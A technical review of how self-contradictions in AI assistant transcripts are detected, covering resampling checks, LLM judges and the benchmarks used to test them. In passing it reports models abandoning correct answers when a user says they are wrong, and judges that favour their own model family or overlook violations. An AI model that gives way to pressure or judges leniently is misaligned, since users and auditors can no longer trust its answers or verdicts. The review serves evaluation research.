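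Another option is to ask the question again later in the conversation, with all the earlier turns still in the assistant's context. This tests whether the assistant sticks to its answer as the conversation goes on. However, the assistant can copy its earlier answer, so agreement is weaker evidence that it would give the same answer independently.

The wording of the repeated question also matters. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that rephrases a question five times, with openings such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes asking the model to check its answer over several rounds and tracking the probability it gives to its first choice, which can reveal a weakening that doesn't yet change the answer. Both designs put pressure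 on the model, and the second explicitly tests resilience to it. If an assistant changes its answer after "You are wrong", it may only be giving way to the user. A neutral repetition would better test whether the original claim was unstable.

### Do current models still vary?

Models from 2026 still give noticeably different results from one attempt to the next. In the benchmark *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), each model attempted about 209 multi-turn tasks three times. GPT-5.5 scored 86.1% when the best of its three attempts counted and 67.1% when all three had to succeed. The benchmark measures task success, so two attempts with the same outcome could still contradict each other, and a failed attempt needn't contain a contradiction.

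The closest test of resampling inside a conversation is in Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026). They gave four open models fixed conversations in which each turn added a clue, for example about a city the model had to guess. After the model answered at each turn, they sampled more answers, for example 20, and used the share that matched the original answer as the model's confidence.

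If this confidence were reliable, it would be close to the model's accuracy, but the average gap for Llama 3.1 70B on the city game was about 57 percentage points. The model was right only about 19% of the time, so its samples must have agreed far more often than they were right. Agreement also barely increased as more clues came in. On a set of quiz questions where the first clue pointed to a single answer, the gap was only about 16 points. Zhang and colleagues measured correctness, not contradiction, but their results suggest that agreement between samples means different things in different conversations.

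### Errors that every sample repeats

A resampling check can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated wrong answers that stayed the same across 15 samples from wrong answers that varied. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on the constant ones. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many constant ones, or slightly more. If that pattern has continued in newer models, resampling will miss a growing share of their mistakes.

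A claim already in the conversation may also make later samples more uniform. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied false claims within single long answers from four small models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on a false claim that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a series. The same could well happen across turns, since a model that has given a wrong closing day will tend to build on it, but Chakrabarti didn't test this.

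### Harmless variation, missing models and cost

Open questions cause the opposite problem. A model asked for a good restaurant may name ten different places in ten samples, and all ten could be sound recommendations. Semantic entropy would be high because the answers don't entail one another, even though they don't conflict. Farquhar and colleagues give a milder example: the method treated a model as uncertain because some answers gave a full date and others only the year. To detect contradictions, it makes more sense to count samples that contradict the original claim than samples that fail to match it.

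Resampling also requires the model that produced the transcript, with the same instructions, settings and tool results. Someone auditing old conversations may have none of these, especially if the provider has withdrawn the model. Another model is a poor substitute because its samples reflect its own uncertainty. In a related test, Manakul and colleagues judged GPT-3's sentences by the probabilities that LLaMA assigned to their words. The correlation with human ratings was 0.22, compared with 0.57 for GPT-3's own probabilities. However, Tan and colleagues found that a second model can help catch constant errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made constant errors.

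The most practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. ChatGPT's descriptions averaged 259 tokens, and Mündler and colleagues' detection step used 79 times as many, or about 20,000. In a transcript with 30 assistant turns, resampling each turn ten times would produce 300 new answers, and the model would have to read the preceding conversation for each turn it resampled.

Some measures of uncertainty take less computation than resampling, but they need the model's word probabilities. *ERGO* (2025) uses the entropy of the next token to monitor conversations without sampling. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) describes a tree of possible replies that includes only branches above a chosen probability, since generating every reply would take too much computation. When only the text is available, it is probably best to search the transcript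 with another detector first and resample only the turns it flags.

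## How much does a language model find when it reads the whole transcript as a judge?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to read a text and return a verdict on it. Unlike an entailment classifier, it can read a whole transcript at once, including the user's questions, and it doesn't need training on labelled pairs. Unlike a resampling check, it also works without the model that produced the transcript. How much it finds depends partly on the model and partly on the prompt.

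### Ways of asking

The simplest prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether the assistant contradicts itself anywhere. For the museum transcript, the right answer is yes, because turn 2 conflicts with turn 1. But a judge could also answer yes because it mistook the correction in turn 5 for a contradiction, and the answer alone would not reveal the mistake.

Asking the judge to quote the conflicting passages makes its answer easier to check, because a reviewer can start with the quotes instead of reading the whole document. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the judge return a yes or no and a list of "mutually contradictory sentences", which is empty if it finds none.

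A judge can also check each new turn against the conversation so far. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, did this for language models that played patients, students and chat partners. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, received the conversation up to a certain line and then the line itself. It had to look for a "CLEAR conflict" with anything the same speaker had said, explain its reasoning in one sentence and list the numbers of the conflicting lines. The consistency score is the share of lines, after the speaker's first, that conflict with nothing earlier:

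C = [c(2) + c(3) + … + c(T)] ÷ (T − 1)

T is the number of lines the speaker has, and c(t) is 1 if line t has no conflict and 0 if it has one. In the museum transcript, turns 2 and 3 each conflict with an earlier turn. Turn 4 doesn't, and turn 5 is exempt if the judge recognises the correction, so the score is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

This method needs one judge call for each assistant turn after the first. A transcript with 30 assistant turns takes 29 calls, compared with 435 for comparing every pair of turns, although each call has to include the earlier conversation. The judge agreed with human ratings in 94% of cases for casual chat and 90% for the student and patient conversations. These figures may overstate how well the judge detects contradictions. It rated at least 90% of lines in the casual chats as consistent, so a judge that never reported a conflict might have agreed with people almost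 as often.

The narrowest prompt contains a question written for one particular conversation. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh et al.) uses this approach, and its self-coherence category tests whether an assistant's final reply is consistent with its earlier ones. Each conversation comes with a yes-or-no question that the judge, GPT-4o, can answer from the final reply alone. For the e-reader conversation, the question might be whether the reply reminds the user to register the device. GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of human raters about 94% of the time, far more often than when it judged without such questions. The judge doesn't have to search for the contradiction, because the person who wrote the question already knew where it would be. This works well for a benchmark, but an auditor with a thousand unread transcripts doesn't have such questions.

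A judge prompted to score "consistency" may not be checking for self-contradiction. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested assistants that look things up with software tools, and used gpt-oss to score each conversation for consistency on a five-level scale from 0 to 1. The judge compares the assistant's claims with the output of the tools, not with the assistant's earlier statements. The scores for the nine assistants, which range from 0.836 to 0.924, therefore don't measure how often they contradict themselves.

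### Contradictions planted in documents

To test how well a judge searches, researchers need texts in which they know where the contradictions are. Li and colleagues made such texts for CONTRADOC by altering existing documents. They had GPT-4 pick several statements from a document, contradict each one and then reword the contradiction, since GPT-4 otherwise tended to change only a few words. Software either replaced the original statement with the contradiction or added the contradiction as an extra sentence, and rejected versions that made the text noticeably less fluent.

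Two annotators then checked each document, with the original statement and the contradiction highlighted, and the researchers reviewed disputed cases. Replacement produced 271 of the contradictory documents and insertion produced 178. These documents are 100 to 2,200 tokens long. Some altered documents did not contradict themselves, and these went into the non-contradictory half of the collection.

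Li and colleagues tested four models from 2022 and 2023. When the models could answer only yes or no, GPT-4 flagged 8.0% of the contradictory documents and GPT-3.5 flagged 0.2%. When they also had to give the conflicting sentences, the figures rose to 39% for GPT-4 and 41% for GPT-3.5. Asking for evidence evidently made the models more likely to report a contradiction.

The table shows the results when models were prompted for evidence. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the counts that Li and colleagues reported. A model counts as locating the contradiction if it answered yes and quoted the altered sentence.

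| Judge | Said yes to contradictory documents | Said yes to other documents | Located the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 6% | 35.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 83% | 76% | 33.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41% | 26% | 16.8% |
| Llama 2 | 95% | 98% | 13.8% |

Llama 2 had high recall because it flagged nearly every text as self-contradictory, and it rarely quoted the right sentence. GPT-4 missed most contradictions, but when it correctly flagged a text, it quoted the altered sentence 92.7% of the time.

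GPT-4 could find many of the contradictions it had failed to report. In another test, it was told that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences. Its list included the altered sentence for 70.2% of the documents, compared with 16% for a random choice. When given one of the two conflicting sentences and asked to find the other, it succeeded 77.2% of the time. This last task resembles checking a new turn against the history, except that the judge is told a contradiction exists.

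CONTRADOC may make the task look easier than it is. GPT-4 wrote the contradictions that it later had to detect, and its own style of contradiction may be easier for it to detect. The scoring also requires a judge to identify only the altered sentence, not the one it conflicts with, so a judge could get credit for flagging a sentence that sounds out of place without identifying what it contradicts.

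### Later methods on the same documents

Two later groups tried to improve detection on CONTRADOC. In *Think Wider, Detect Sharper*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had noticed that these models, when asked to reason step by step, considered only some of the relevant sentences, and that which sentences they considered and what verdict they reached could change between runs.

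Another model, DeepSeek-V3, made the training documents by inserting, replacing, deleting or swapping sentences. The small models learned first from worked examples by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and then by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score depended on the verdict, the quoted evidence and the format of the answer, and it was higher when the model mentioned more of the document's numbered sentences in its reasoning. Llama mentioned 24.5% of the sentences after the worked examples and 84.9% after the full training.

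The paper reports that training raised Llama's accuracy from 38.5% to 51.1%, where a correct answer on a contradictory document must include the right evidence. But the 38.5% is for the untrained model with step-by-step reasoning. Without it, the untrained model scored 48.1%, mostly by answering that there was no contradiction, and located only 10.0% of the contradictions. The untrained model with reasoning located 43.2%, and the trained model located 45.2%. Training therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms, from about 66% of the non-contradictory documents to about 43%.

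Tan and colleagues changed the procedure and left the models as they were. In their method, redact-and-retry, software deletes the sentences that the judge has quoted and gives it the shortened document, repeating this until the judge reports no inconsistencies. The judge then reviews all the sentences it has quoted and keeps those it still labels inconsistent. The researchers compared this method with asking the judge once, and with asking it to review its first answer and change it unless it was very confident.

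| Judge and method | Year of paper | Located the contradiction | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked once | 2023 | 35.6% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | 2025 | 43.2% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 2025 | 45.2% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, asked once | 2026 | 41.2% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, asked once | 2026 | 53.6% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, reviewing its answer | 2026 | 49.0% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, redact-and-retry | 2026 | 57.1% | 40% |

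Tan and colleagues accepted looser matches between the quoted sentence and the altered one, so small differences between the papers' results mean little. Still, GPT-4o located clearly more contradictions than GPT-4 and raised far more false alarms.

Redact-and-retry improved GPT-4o's result by only 3.5 percentage points and did not improve Llama 3.2 90B's. Having GPT-4o review its answer looks more useful for an audit, because the review removed almost two thirds of the false alarms and lost few of the contradictions it had found. If one document in 20 were contradictory, about 20% of GPT-4o's flags would be right after the review, compared with about 9% when it answered only once. The same instruction worked badly for Llama 3.2 90B, which located only 19.6% of the contradictions with it.

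Deleting sentences can also hide a conflict. In the museum transcript, turn 2 conflicts with both turn 1 and turn 3. If the judge quotes turns 1 and 2 and the software deletes them, the judge can no longer find the conflict between turns 2 and 3. It would be better to keep the text intact and tell the judge which pairs it has already reported.

Every judge in the table is at least two generations old. Current models would very probably do better, but these scores don't show by how much.

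### Short conversations

In *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested judges on conversations, whereas the documents in CONTRADOC have a single author and no user. They had a 2023 version of ChatGPT write 6,130 conversations in which one speaker contradicts themselves, and explain each contradiction. In one, a speaker says they can't eat spicy food and later claims to eat it every day. The conversations without contradictions came from two older collections.

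Without special training, small open models did poorly at judging whether a conversation contained a contradiction. Vicuna 7B was right 64.1% of the time and Mistral 7B 63.8%, slightly worse than a trained RoBERTa classifier at 68.3%. Llama 3 8B found 96.1% of the contradictions, but its accuracy was only 49.9%, so it must have labeled almost every conversation as contradictory. After training on conversations from the same dataset, the models reached 95.2% to 97.4% accuracy.

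Those high scores are suspicious because the two kinds of conversation came from different sources. A model could do well by learning to recognise ChatGPT's style. A fairer test would take both kinds from ChatGPT, or delete the contradicted statements, as Nie and colleagues did.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether the models could explain the contradictions. They automatically scored each explanation's similarity to ChatGPT's, then had people judge 200 explanations and set a pass mark that excluded all the invalid ones. Only 10.6% of the untrained Mistral's explanations passed, compared with 86.6% after training. This probably understates the untrained model's ability, since irrelevant text and repetition of the conversation lowered the score. But human raters also preferred the trained model, giving its explanations an average of 1.77 out of 2 for agreement with the reference, compared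 with 0.82 before training. Even the trained models explained fewer contradictions than they detected.

Larger models have since become much better at this task without special training, and a GPT-5 judge has reached an F1 of 89.1% on contradictory dialogues. But Wen and colleagues' conversations average only 46.5 words, shorter than many single answers from an assistant. Good results on them show that a judge can recognise a contradiction in a short text, but it may still miss one in a transcript of thousands of words.

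### Length and distance

GPT-4's results on CONTRADOC don't show the pattern seen in human readers, who find contradictions harder to spot when the text is longer or the conflicting statements are farther apart. The table gives the share of documents in which the altered sentence was among the five GPT-4 picked as most suspicious.

| | Documents | Found by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Length of document** | | |
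| 100–500 tokens | 50 | 64.0% |
| 500–1,000 tokens | 184 | 69.6% |
| 1,000–1,500 tokens | 143 | 74.1% |
| 1,500–2,200 tokens | 72 | 68.1% |
| **Distance between statements** | | |
| Within one sentence | 73 | 50.7% |
| Up to four sentences apart | 220 | 63.2% |
| More than four sentences apart | 155 | 89.0% |

Length made little difference, and GPT-4 did best when the contradictory statements were furthest apart. Li and colleagues suggest that the kind of contradiction matters more than the distance. GPT-4 found 87.7% of contradictions involving numbers and 85.1% of those involving negation, but only 50.0% of those involving emotions, such as a rescue team that searches "worriedly" and then "happily". If contradictions in emotion tend to be close together and contradictions in number far apart, distance will appear to help even if it has no effect or a harmful one.

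A transcript is also usually much longer than these documents. With 30 answers of 300 words each, the assistant's side alone is 9,000 words, several times the length of the longest document in CONTRADOC. It is risky to assume that a judge performs equally well at both lengths.

Longer texts can also contain more than one contradiction. To test such cases, Tan and colleagues joined pairs of contradictory documents, producing documents with two altered sentences each and an average length of 76 sentences. They ran GPT-4o several times on each document, took the majority verdict and pooled the evidence. GPT-4o flagged 87.8% of the joined documents as contradictory, compared with 78.7% of those with one contradiction, because finding either contradiction was enough. But it located both altered sentences in only 4.6% of the joined documents, and exactly one in roughly seven out of ten.

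A judge that reads the whole transcript once may report a single example and stop, even when the prompt asks for all the evidence. Counting its quotations would underestimate the number of contradictions, and the error would grow with transcript length. Checking each turn against the earlier turns should reduce this problem, because the judge has to give a separate answer for every turn.

However, the judge needs the full history for that. In a case from Gholami and colleagues, an assistant looked up a user's cryptocurrency wallet and correctly reported two balances. When the user asked for a breakdown, a second tool returned an empty list, and the assistant repeated the earlier figures. A judge that checked whether the assistant had completed each request saw only the part of the conversation about the breakdown, and wrongly flagged the balances as invented. Cutting a transcript into sections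 can cause false alarms as well as hide conflicts between sections.

Researchers could isolate the effect of distance by planting the same pair of conflicting statements in the same transcript and changing only the number of turns between them. They could then lengthen the transcript while keeping that distance fixed. If a judge hasn't been tested this way, repeating the relevant earlier turns next to the new one is safer than relying on the judge to find them.

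## How stable and impartial are a judge's verdicts?

A judge may flag a contradiction on one reading of a transcript and miss it on the next. Its verdict may also depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as which claim comes first in the prompt or which company's model wrote the transcript. And a judge can be right for the wrong reason, as when it flags the museum transcript only because of the correction in turn 5.

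*RankJudge*, which compares 21 judges, has a scoring rule that catches many right answers of this last kind.

### One mistake in one turn

Each test item is a pair of conversations about the same machine-learning paper, biomedical text or company annual report. GPT-5.5 wrote both. The assistant makes no clear mistake in one conversation and a single mistake, in a single turn, in the other. The mistake is one of seven types: contradicting itself (which here includes merely shifting a qualifier), evading the question, burying the answer, inventing an answer, forgetting an instruction, failing to ask for clarification, or refusing a question it could have answered.

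The two conversations differ throughout, so a judge can't find the mistake by looking for the one sentence that changed. But both put the assistant in a similar position. If the mistake is an invented answer, the user in both conversations asks something the document doesn't cover, and the better assistant admits it doesn't know.

The judge must name the worse conversation, the turn with the mistake and the type of mistake, and scores only if all three are right. A judge guessing at random would pick the right conversation half the time. With three assistant turns per conversation, it would get all three answers right about once in 42 attempts.

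In one published example involving an evasive answer, 17 of the 21 judges picked the right conversation from the pair, but four of those 17 blamed the wrong turn. An ordinary accuracy score would count those four verdicts as correct.

Of the 1,200 pairs that GPT-5.5 wrote, 652 remained after filtering.

| Pairs remaining after each step | All types | Self-contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 1,200 | 132 |
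| Checking that the plan makes sense | 1,194 | 131 |
| Checking that the conversations follow it | 1,031 | 117 |
| Checking all other claims against the document | 821 | 96 |
| Dropping pairs that don't separate the judges | 703 | 94 |
| Human review of a sample | 686 | 92 |
| Dropping the hardest 5% | 652 | 88 |

GPT-5.5 also did the first three checks, this time given the intended location of the mistake. The next step dropped pairs on which all the judges succeeded or all of them failed. This removed 52 of the 156 invented answers but only 2 of the 96 contradictions, so for nearly every contradiction, some judges succeeded and others failed.

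The researchers reviewed 120 of the remaining pairs by hand and removed 17 as ambiguous or mislabelled. They describe the error rate as low, but 17 in 120 is about 14%, and most pairs got no such review. The errors clustered among the pairs that judges found hardest, so the researchers dropped the hardest 5%. This cut may also have removed some real contradictions that were just hard to judge. The review tool showed the researchers the judges' verdicts and reasoning, so their review wasn't independent of the judges.

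### How the judges did

*RankJudge* rates judges on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, by treating each attempt as a match between a judge and a pair of conversations. Hard pairs get high ratings as well. The judge's chance of success is

P = 1 ÷ [1 + 10^((R_pair − R_judge) ÷ 400)]

where R is the rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1959, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, had the lowest, 762. On a pair rated 1500, the formula gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a 93% chance of naming the conversation, turn and type correctly, and gpt-oss-20b about 1%.

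These ratings pool all seven types of mistake, so they don't show which judge is best at finding contradictions. The judges' labels give some indication, since the four strongest judges usually labelled contradictions correctly, while the four weakest called many of them evasion. Some judges that mislabelled a contradiction may still have noticed the conflict. The order of the judges hardly changed when the researchers stopped requiring the correct label.

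Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's headline model, ranked only 11th, with a rating of 1510. The researchers studied its errors and wrote four new prompts to prevent them. The prompts variously gave hints about easily confused types, made the judge compare several candidate types, added decision rules, and had it answer five diagnostic questions before deciding. One of those questions was whether the flawed turn conflicted with anything the assistant had said earlier. None of the prompts made Opus 4.7 as accurate as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, with the original prompt.

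The researchers conclude that rewording a prompt can't make up for a weaker judge. However, their explanation is that Opus 4.7 adjusts how long it thinks and often stops too soon. It used an average of 549 tokens per pair, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If stopping too soon is the cause, the problem may be a setting rather than the model's ability. The researchers left the thinking settings at their defaults, so they didn't test this.

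### When the judge doesn't know there is a mistake

The prompt in *RankJudge* tells the judge that exactly one reply in the worse conversation is problematic. An auditor's judge has no such information, and most of the turns it reads will be fine. Since every pair contains a mistake, the main test can't measure how often a judge flags a clean transcript.

The judge also receives the document that the conversations are about. The assistant's earlier claim agrees with that document, so the judge can often find the contradiction by checking the later claim against the document, without comparing the two turns. Replies are only two to five sentences long, which also makes the contradiction easier to find.

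In a variant of the test, judges saw one conversation at a time, rated it from 1 to 10 and said whether it contained a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the clean conversations more than 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones. The gap was under 1 point for the three weakest judges. This variant is closer to an audit, but *RankJudge* does not report how often judges saw mistakes in clean conversations.

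A study of a different task suggests how much a judge can miss when it hasn't been told whether anything is wrong. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) gave seven models research briefs with five to eight hard constraints each, such as a budget limit. In the main condition, the user asked over several turns for a more novel or elaborate proposal. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the final proposals from 0 to 4 on how well they kept to the constraints.

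Human raters then labelled a sample without knowing which model had written each proposal or whether the user had applied pressure. They found 27 outright violations among 486 constraints, while a judge that checked the same constraints one by one found none. Including constraints that a proposal only stretched, the totals were 61 for the raters and 26 for the judge. When scoring whole proposals, the judge gave low scores to only 5 of the 30 in which the raters had found a violation (16.7%), and wrongly gave low scores to 2 of the other 79.

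Broken constraints and self-contradictions are different errors, but checking for either means comparing a later text with an earlier one. A contradiction judge could well be just as lenient. It would then miss contradictions, while the few it flagged would look reassuringly accurate.

### Reading the same text twice

Setting a model's temperature to zero is supposed to make its output repeatable, because the model then always picks the most probable next token. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four judges at temperature zero, ten times each on the same material. The judges chose between two answers to a user's question, so their verdicts were preferences, not findings of contradiction.

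An item's flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that give different verdicts on it. If seven of ten runs favour one answer and three the other, 21 of the 45 pairs differ, for a flip rate of 47%. Averaged over all the items in one benchmark, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 5% to 10%, depending on the benchmark. Ayyagari suspects the variation comes from how cloud services batch requests, but didn't isolate the cause.

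Verdicts vary more when random sampling is on. Two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had average flip rates of about 14% over 29 tasks, and one of them reached 56% on a single reasoning question. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a spot check in which an LLM judge gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items.

Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* (2025) includes the test closest to contradiction detection, in which three open models each judged three times whether a summary was consistent with its source article. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, Llama 3.1 70B's agreement with itself was only 0.33, compared with 0.63 for a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. Current judges may do better, since the newest of the three models was the most consistent and all three are older than the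 strongest judges in *RankJudge*.

Verdicts vary mostly in close cases. On items where Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at all, its flip rate averaged about 40%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also tested Jev, a model that gives the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes, Jev's verdict changed only on items where that probability was, on average, within 0.1 of 0.5.

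Averages over many items are steadier than single verdicts. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ran GPT-4o mini ten times on 200 items per task. The uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the full range between models, but about as large as the gap between neighboring models in the ranking. An auditor estimating a contradiction rate over thousands of turns can therefore tolerate some flipped verdicts, but someone who has to act on a single flag can't.

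### Changing the order or the wording

Contradiction is symmetric, so swapping two claims shouldn't change the verdict, but with language models it sometimes does. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) swapped the sentences in contradictory pairs about mathematics, and about one verdict in ten changed. *ECon* (2024) asked models whether two pieces of evidence conflicted and also found that accuracy depended on which came first.

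Ayyagari found no such effect on the overall winner in a small preference test, but one of the two models compared was clearly stronger, which could have hidden a slight bias.

A prompt that swaps the order of claims from a transcript should keep their turn numbers. In the museum example, turn 5 is a correction only because it comes after turns 1 and 3. Without the numbers, a change in the judge's verdict after the swap may be justified.

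A prompt's wording mainly affects how much a judge reports. In *ECon*, three versions of the question changed the share of real conflicts that the models found, while precision generally varied by less than half a percentage point. Wording can also affect severity scores, as Kruthof's results show. Of the proposals under pressure that counted as non-compliant, Opus 4.6 gave 91.1% a 3 out of 4, meaning they had only stretched a constraint. When a judge was prompted to be sceptical, 87.0% of such proposals from five of the models scored below 3. Two audits with differently worded prompts could therefore report quite different contradiction rates for the same assistant.

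### Judging one's own family

*RankJudge* tested whether GPT-5.5 had an advantage as a judge because it had written the conversations. Opus 4.7 wrote a smaller set for comparison, of which 107 pairs passed filtering. On this set, GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th place, and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to 3rd. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first both times.

The paper calls this self-preference, but a judge's preference for its own style can't easily explain it, because the same model wrote both conversations in each pair. More probably, a model is good at recognising the kind of mistake it would write itself. If so, a judge will score above its true ability on any test whose contradictions it wrote, but it won't necessarily be lenient towards its own transcripts.

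Other studies have looked for leniency directly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Each judge ranked its own model's answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were modestly less likely to rule an answer unacceptable if it came from their own model family, after allowing for the strictness of each judge and the quality of each model's answers.

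Allowing for differences in answer quality matters because, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains, a simple comparison can make a judge look biased when it is favoring better answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores to control for these differences and found no significant family preference in any of the three families it tested.

A judge's general strictness can matter more than its model family. In Kruthof's study, GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals 0.535 points lower on average than Opus 4.6 did. Under pressure, GPT-5.4 judged 42.1% of its own proposals non-compliant, while Opus 4.6 judged only 7.9% of those same proposals non-compliant. The gap between the judges was widest for proposals by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have favoured a model from its own family, or GPT-5.4 may have penalised one from a competing family, and the data can't show which.

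None of these studies measured leniency towards self-contradictions. A judge that has to find two incompatible statements probably has less room for favouritism than one that ranks answers by quality, but it would still have some in ambiguous cases.

### Do the usual remedies work?

Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs helps a little. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test, the majority of three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single run, while switching off random sampling lowered accuracy slightly. Voting favours whichever verdict the judge gives more often, so it reduces occasional errors but makes frequent ones more common. If a judge flags a particular contradiction in 70% of runs, a majority of three will flag it about 78% of the time. If it flags the contradiction in only 30% of runs, the majority will do so about 22% of the time. Repetition is perhaps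 more useful for finding items on which the verdict varies, so that a person can review them.

Comparing judges from different developers reveals disagreements that rerunning one judge can't. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as one model beating another. Twelve held in every run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held for every judge that evaluated them. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because they may all overlook the same contradiction. The subtitle of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* describes the judges it compares as "wrong in the same places".

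Barring judges from assessing their own family can also make comparisons unfair, because different models may then get different judges. In the original version of Kruthof's study, Opus 4.6 scored every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was scored by GPT-5.4, a stricter judge. Sonnet's results therefore looked worse relative to the others than they would have with a single judge. It is fairer to have each judge score every assistant and to report each judge's results separately.

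If the judge has to quote the conflicting passages, software can confirm that both appear in the transcript and that the assistant wrote them, which rules out invented evidence, but it can't confirm that the passages conflict. Asking for evidence led GPT-4 to report more of the contradictions in CONTRADOC, but there is little sign that it makes a judge better at telling mistakes apart. Three of the four failed prompts for Opus 4.7 required specific evidence for each candidate type of mistake, though not exact quotations.

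The remaining remedy is a fixed reference set of human-labelled transcripts, on which the auditor retests the judge whenever its model or prompt changes. Fixing the model version isn't enough, because providers withdraw old versions, as happened to one judge Ayyagari had planned to use. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge changed the order of about 5 of 45 pairs of models. With a reference set, the auditor could check whether such a change had also altered the judge's recall or false-alarm rate.

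Comparing judges with human labels is also the only one of these remedies that can expose an error all the judges share. Kruthof found the missed violations by comparing the judge with people. The human labels need checking too, and the set should include clean transcripts and contradictions that assistants made by accident, not only ones that a model wrote on purpose.

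## Does it help to break the conversation into separate claims first?

Contradictions are easy to overlook when the conflicting sentences are in long answers. Breaking the conversation into claims lets software check each one separately. This helps some models find more contradictions, as long as they also receive the conversation. In the main test of the idea, however, the strongest model did slightly better when it judged the whole dialogue without this step.

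Splitting a transcript into claims also makes it slow to compare every claim with every other. Suppose a transcript has 100 assistant turns with four claims in each, close to the average of 3.9 in the short answers that annotators labelled for *VISTA*. The 400 claims form 400 × 399 ÷ 2 = 79,800 pairs. At one second per pair, a language model would need about 22 hours to check them all, and doubling the number of turns would roughly quadruple the time.

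Most pairs of claims in a transcript are unrelated. A pipeline that uses less compute therefore extracts the claims, retrieves the pairs most likely to conflict, filters those with an entailment classifier, and sends only the remaining pairs to a larger model.

### Extracting the claims

A sentence like "It's closed then" means little outside its conversation, so the software has to rewrite it as something like "The city museum is closed on Mondays." A language model usually does this. In *VISTA*, the model reads each turn together with the earlier conversation, replaces pronouns with names and lists every separate claim.

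The list includes presuppositions, which are things that a sentence takes for granted. From "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique", the model extracts one claim about embroidery and another about what the assistant didn't know. Listing presuppositions can make a conflict easier to find. In the museum transcript, turn 2 recommends a visit on Monday morning, which presupposes that the museum is open then. Once this is on the list, its conflict with "The city museum is closed on Mondays" is plain.

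The extraction step works better with the earlier conversation. On a set of dialogues about Wikipedia topics, VISTA with DeepSeek-V3 was 81.7% accurate at identifying turns with unsupported content. Accuracy fell to 77.2% when the researchers withheld the earlier conversation from this step, and to 70.2% when they removed the worked examples from the prompts. The test measured unsupported content rather than contradictions, but a contradiction detector also depends on extraction, because later steps can't recover a claim that the first step missed.

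### Choosing which pairs to compare

Software can find related claims by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and are similar for texts with similar meanings. Comparing each of the 400 claims with only its five nearest neighbours would leave at most 2,000 pairs, about 2.5% of the original number.

中島, 田宮 and 柿崎 (2026), of the technology company NEC, tested retrieval and filtering on Japanese documents in *意味的類似度とNLIによる候補絞り込みを用いたRAGデータベースのレコード間矛盾検知*, which was published without peer review. They had GPT-4o write an altered version of each of 250 documents to contradict the original. Together, the 500 documents form 124,750 pairs, of which 250 were planted contradictions.

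One version of the pipeline retrieved the five most similar documents for each document, leaving at most 2,500 pairs. Other versions grouped similar documents into clusters and compared only documents in the same cluster. An entailment classifier then compared every sentence in one document of a pair with every sentence in the other. If the highest probability of contradiction reached 0.7, GPT-4o mini received both documents and answered yes or no.

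With the entailment filter, GPT-4o mini processed between 64.1% and 68.5% as many tokens as without the filter. The table shows the effect on accuracy.

| How the software chose pairs | Precision without filter | Precision with filter | Recall without filter | Recall with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five nearest documents | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| K-means clusters | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
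| Hierarchical clusters | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
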